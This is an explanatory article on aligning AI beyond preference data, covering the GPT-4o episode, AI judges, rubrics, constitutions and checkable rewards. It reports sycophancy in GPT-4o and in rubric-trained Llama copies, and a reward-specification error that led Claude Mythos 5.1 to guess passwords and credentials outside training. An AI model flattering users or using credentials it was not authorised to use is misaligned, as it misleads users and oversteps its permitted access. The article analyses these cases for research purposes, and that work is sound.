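"Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment" argues that a preference leaves out the content of the values behind it. A rater may choose one answer because it is kind and another because it is accurate, and both choices look the same in the data. Some values may also be incommensurable, meaning no common scale can rank them. A person may think neither a frank answer nor a comforting one is better, without thinking they are equally good, yet a reward model has to score both on one scale. Finally, a theory of how to satisfy preferences consistently does not determine which preferences are acceptable.

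Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose aligning an AI system with standards that suit its social role, such as general assistant, and having everyone affected negotiate those standards. A doctor's duties, similarly, depend on more than what the patient prefers. On this view, GPT-4o failed because it violated the standards of a good adviser, even though users liked its answers.

Defenders of preference data can reply that they use preferences as evidence of what is valuable, not as the definition of it. OpenAI took roughly this position after the GPT-4o episode, when it said that it was responsible for interpreting user feedback correctly. The reply is sound, but anyone who makes it concedes much of the objection, because a developer then needs some other standard to decide which preferences to discount.

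Developers could also collect better preferences by asking people to judge answers after checking the facts or living with the consequences of the advice. OpenAI said it would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That would help developers detect advice that users come to regret, but not falsehoods that users never discover or harm to other people.

People disagree about written standards as they do about answers, and somebody still has to decide whether a particular answer meets the standard. Comparisons can help with that decision, because a rater who cannot define tact may still recognise the more tactful of two replies. A company can also ask raters to judge by the standard of a role instead of by personal taste. The objection is therefore stronger against treating approval as the goal than against collecting comparisons.

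### What supplies the selecting signal in 2026

Developers now combine several kinds of signal, and some that replace human comparisons still count as preference data.

| Signal | Where the judgement comes from | Preference data? |
|---|---|---|
| Human comparison | A person chooses the better of two or more answers | Yes |
| AI comparison | A model makes that choice, often by written principles | Yes |
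| User rating | A user approves or disapproves of one answer | No, but it records approval |
| Rubric score | A model scores one answer against written criteria | No |
| Checkable reward | A program tests whether the answer or result is correct | No |
| Constitution documents and demonstrations | Developers write or select the text beforehand | No |

Developers still use human feedback. Anthropic's September 2026 system card says that crowd workers help improve its models through "preference selection", safety evaluation and adversarial testing. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that about 50,000 people produced around 133 million exchanges on the company's human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026. Some of these exchanges may not include a comparison, so the figures indicate the scale of human involvement rather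 than the amount of preference data. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 says that the model's training data also include material from users, human trainers and researchers.

Developers have used AI judges alongside human raters for years, including for Claude 2's reward model. AI judges are cheaper than human raters and can apply a written principle to millions of answers. A judge's choice between two answers has the same form as a human's, so the mathematics of reward models and DPO applies unchanged. However, the preference now depends on the principles and on how the judging model interprets them.

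Anthropic published the current version of Claude's constitution in January 2026 and says that post-training aims to produce an assistant whose behaviour matches the values in it. A constitution can guide training without a judge. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* describes training on documents about the constitution and on chats that show it applied to hard questions, followed by reinforcement learning in varied environments. The model learns the standard directly from these documents and chats, so they replace preference data for that part of the training.

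#### Rubrics

A rubric breaks a standard into criteria that a model can score, such as whether an answer acknowledges uncertainty. The training algorithm may still make comparisons. GRPO, for example, samples a group of answers to each prompt and converts their scores $r_i$ into

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma},$$

where $\mu$ is the group's average score and $\sigma$ its standard deviation. It makes answers with a positive $\hat{A}_i$ more likely and those with a negative one less likely. Four answers with scores of 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1 get values of about 1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. As in the Bradley-Terry model, only differences between scores matter, although no judge has compared the answers directly.

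Rubrics can also bring back the sycophancy that developers hoped to avoid by replacing human raters. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write rubrics for 20 admirable qualities, such as supportiveness and empathy, without mentioning sycophancy. The rubric for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

The researchers then used GRPO to train copies of a small Llama model, some with rubrics that emphasised one of the qualities and others with rubrics that favoured its opposite. After 1,000 steps, the first group agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of tests and the second in 36.9%. The gap between the two groups had grown throughout training, from 0.3 points after ten steps. A copy trained with a neutral judge agreed inappropriately in 37.9% of tests after 1,000 steps.

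These differences are small, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues picked the qualities because they were likely to produce them. For 20 qualities chosen at random, the effect went in both directions. The experiment shows that a well-meant principle can become a bad criterion, but not how often this happens in commercial training.

#### Checkable rewards

For mathematics and code, a program can often check an answer by comparing it with a known result, running tests or checking a proof. Rewards based on these checks replace preference data most completely, and a correct checker doesn't reward agreement with the user for its own sake. Shapira and colleagues regard a bias towards agreement in a checkable reward as an error in its specification, whereas in preference data it reflects what the raters preferred.

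Anthropic discovered a specification error while training Claude Mythos 5.1. Some environments for practising computer use had accidentally rewarded the model for guessing passwords and other credentials, and the model began doing the same in computer-use environments outside the training set. Anthropic audited all the computer-use training environments and removed the faulty ones from later training runs.

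A program that checks only whether the task is complete will give the same reward to a model that guessed a password and one that used authorised access. Rewarding them differently requires a judgement that authorised access is better. Developers can write that judgement into a rule, a rubric or a constitution, or ask people to compare the two attempts.
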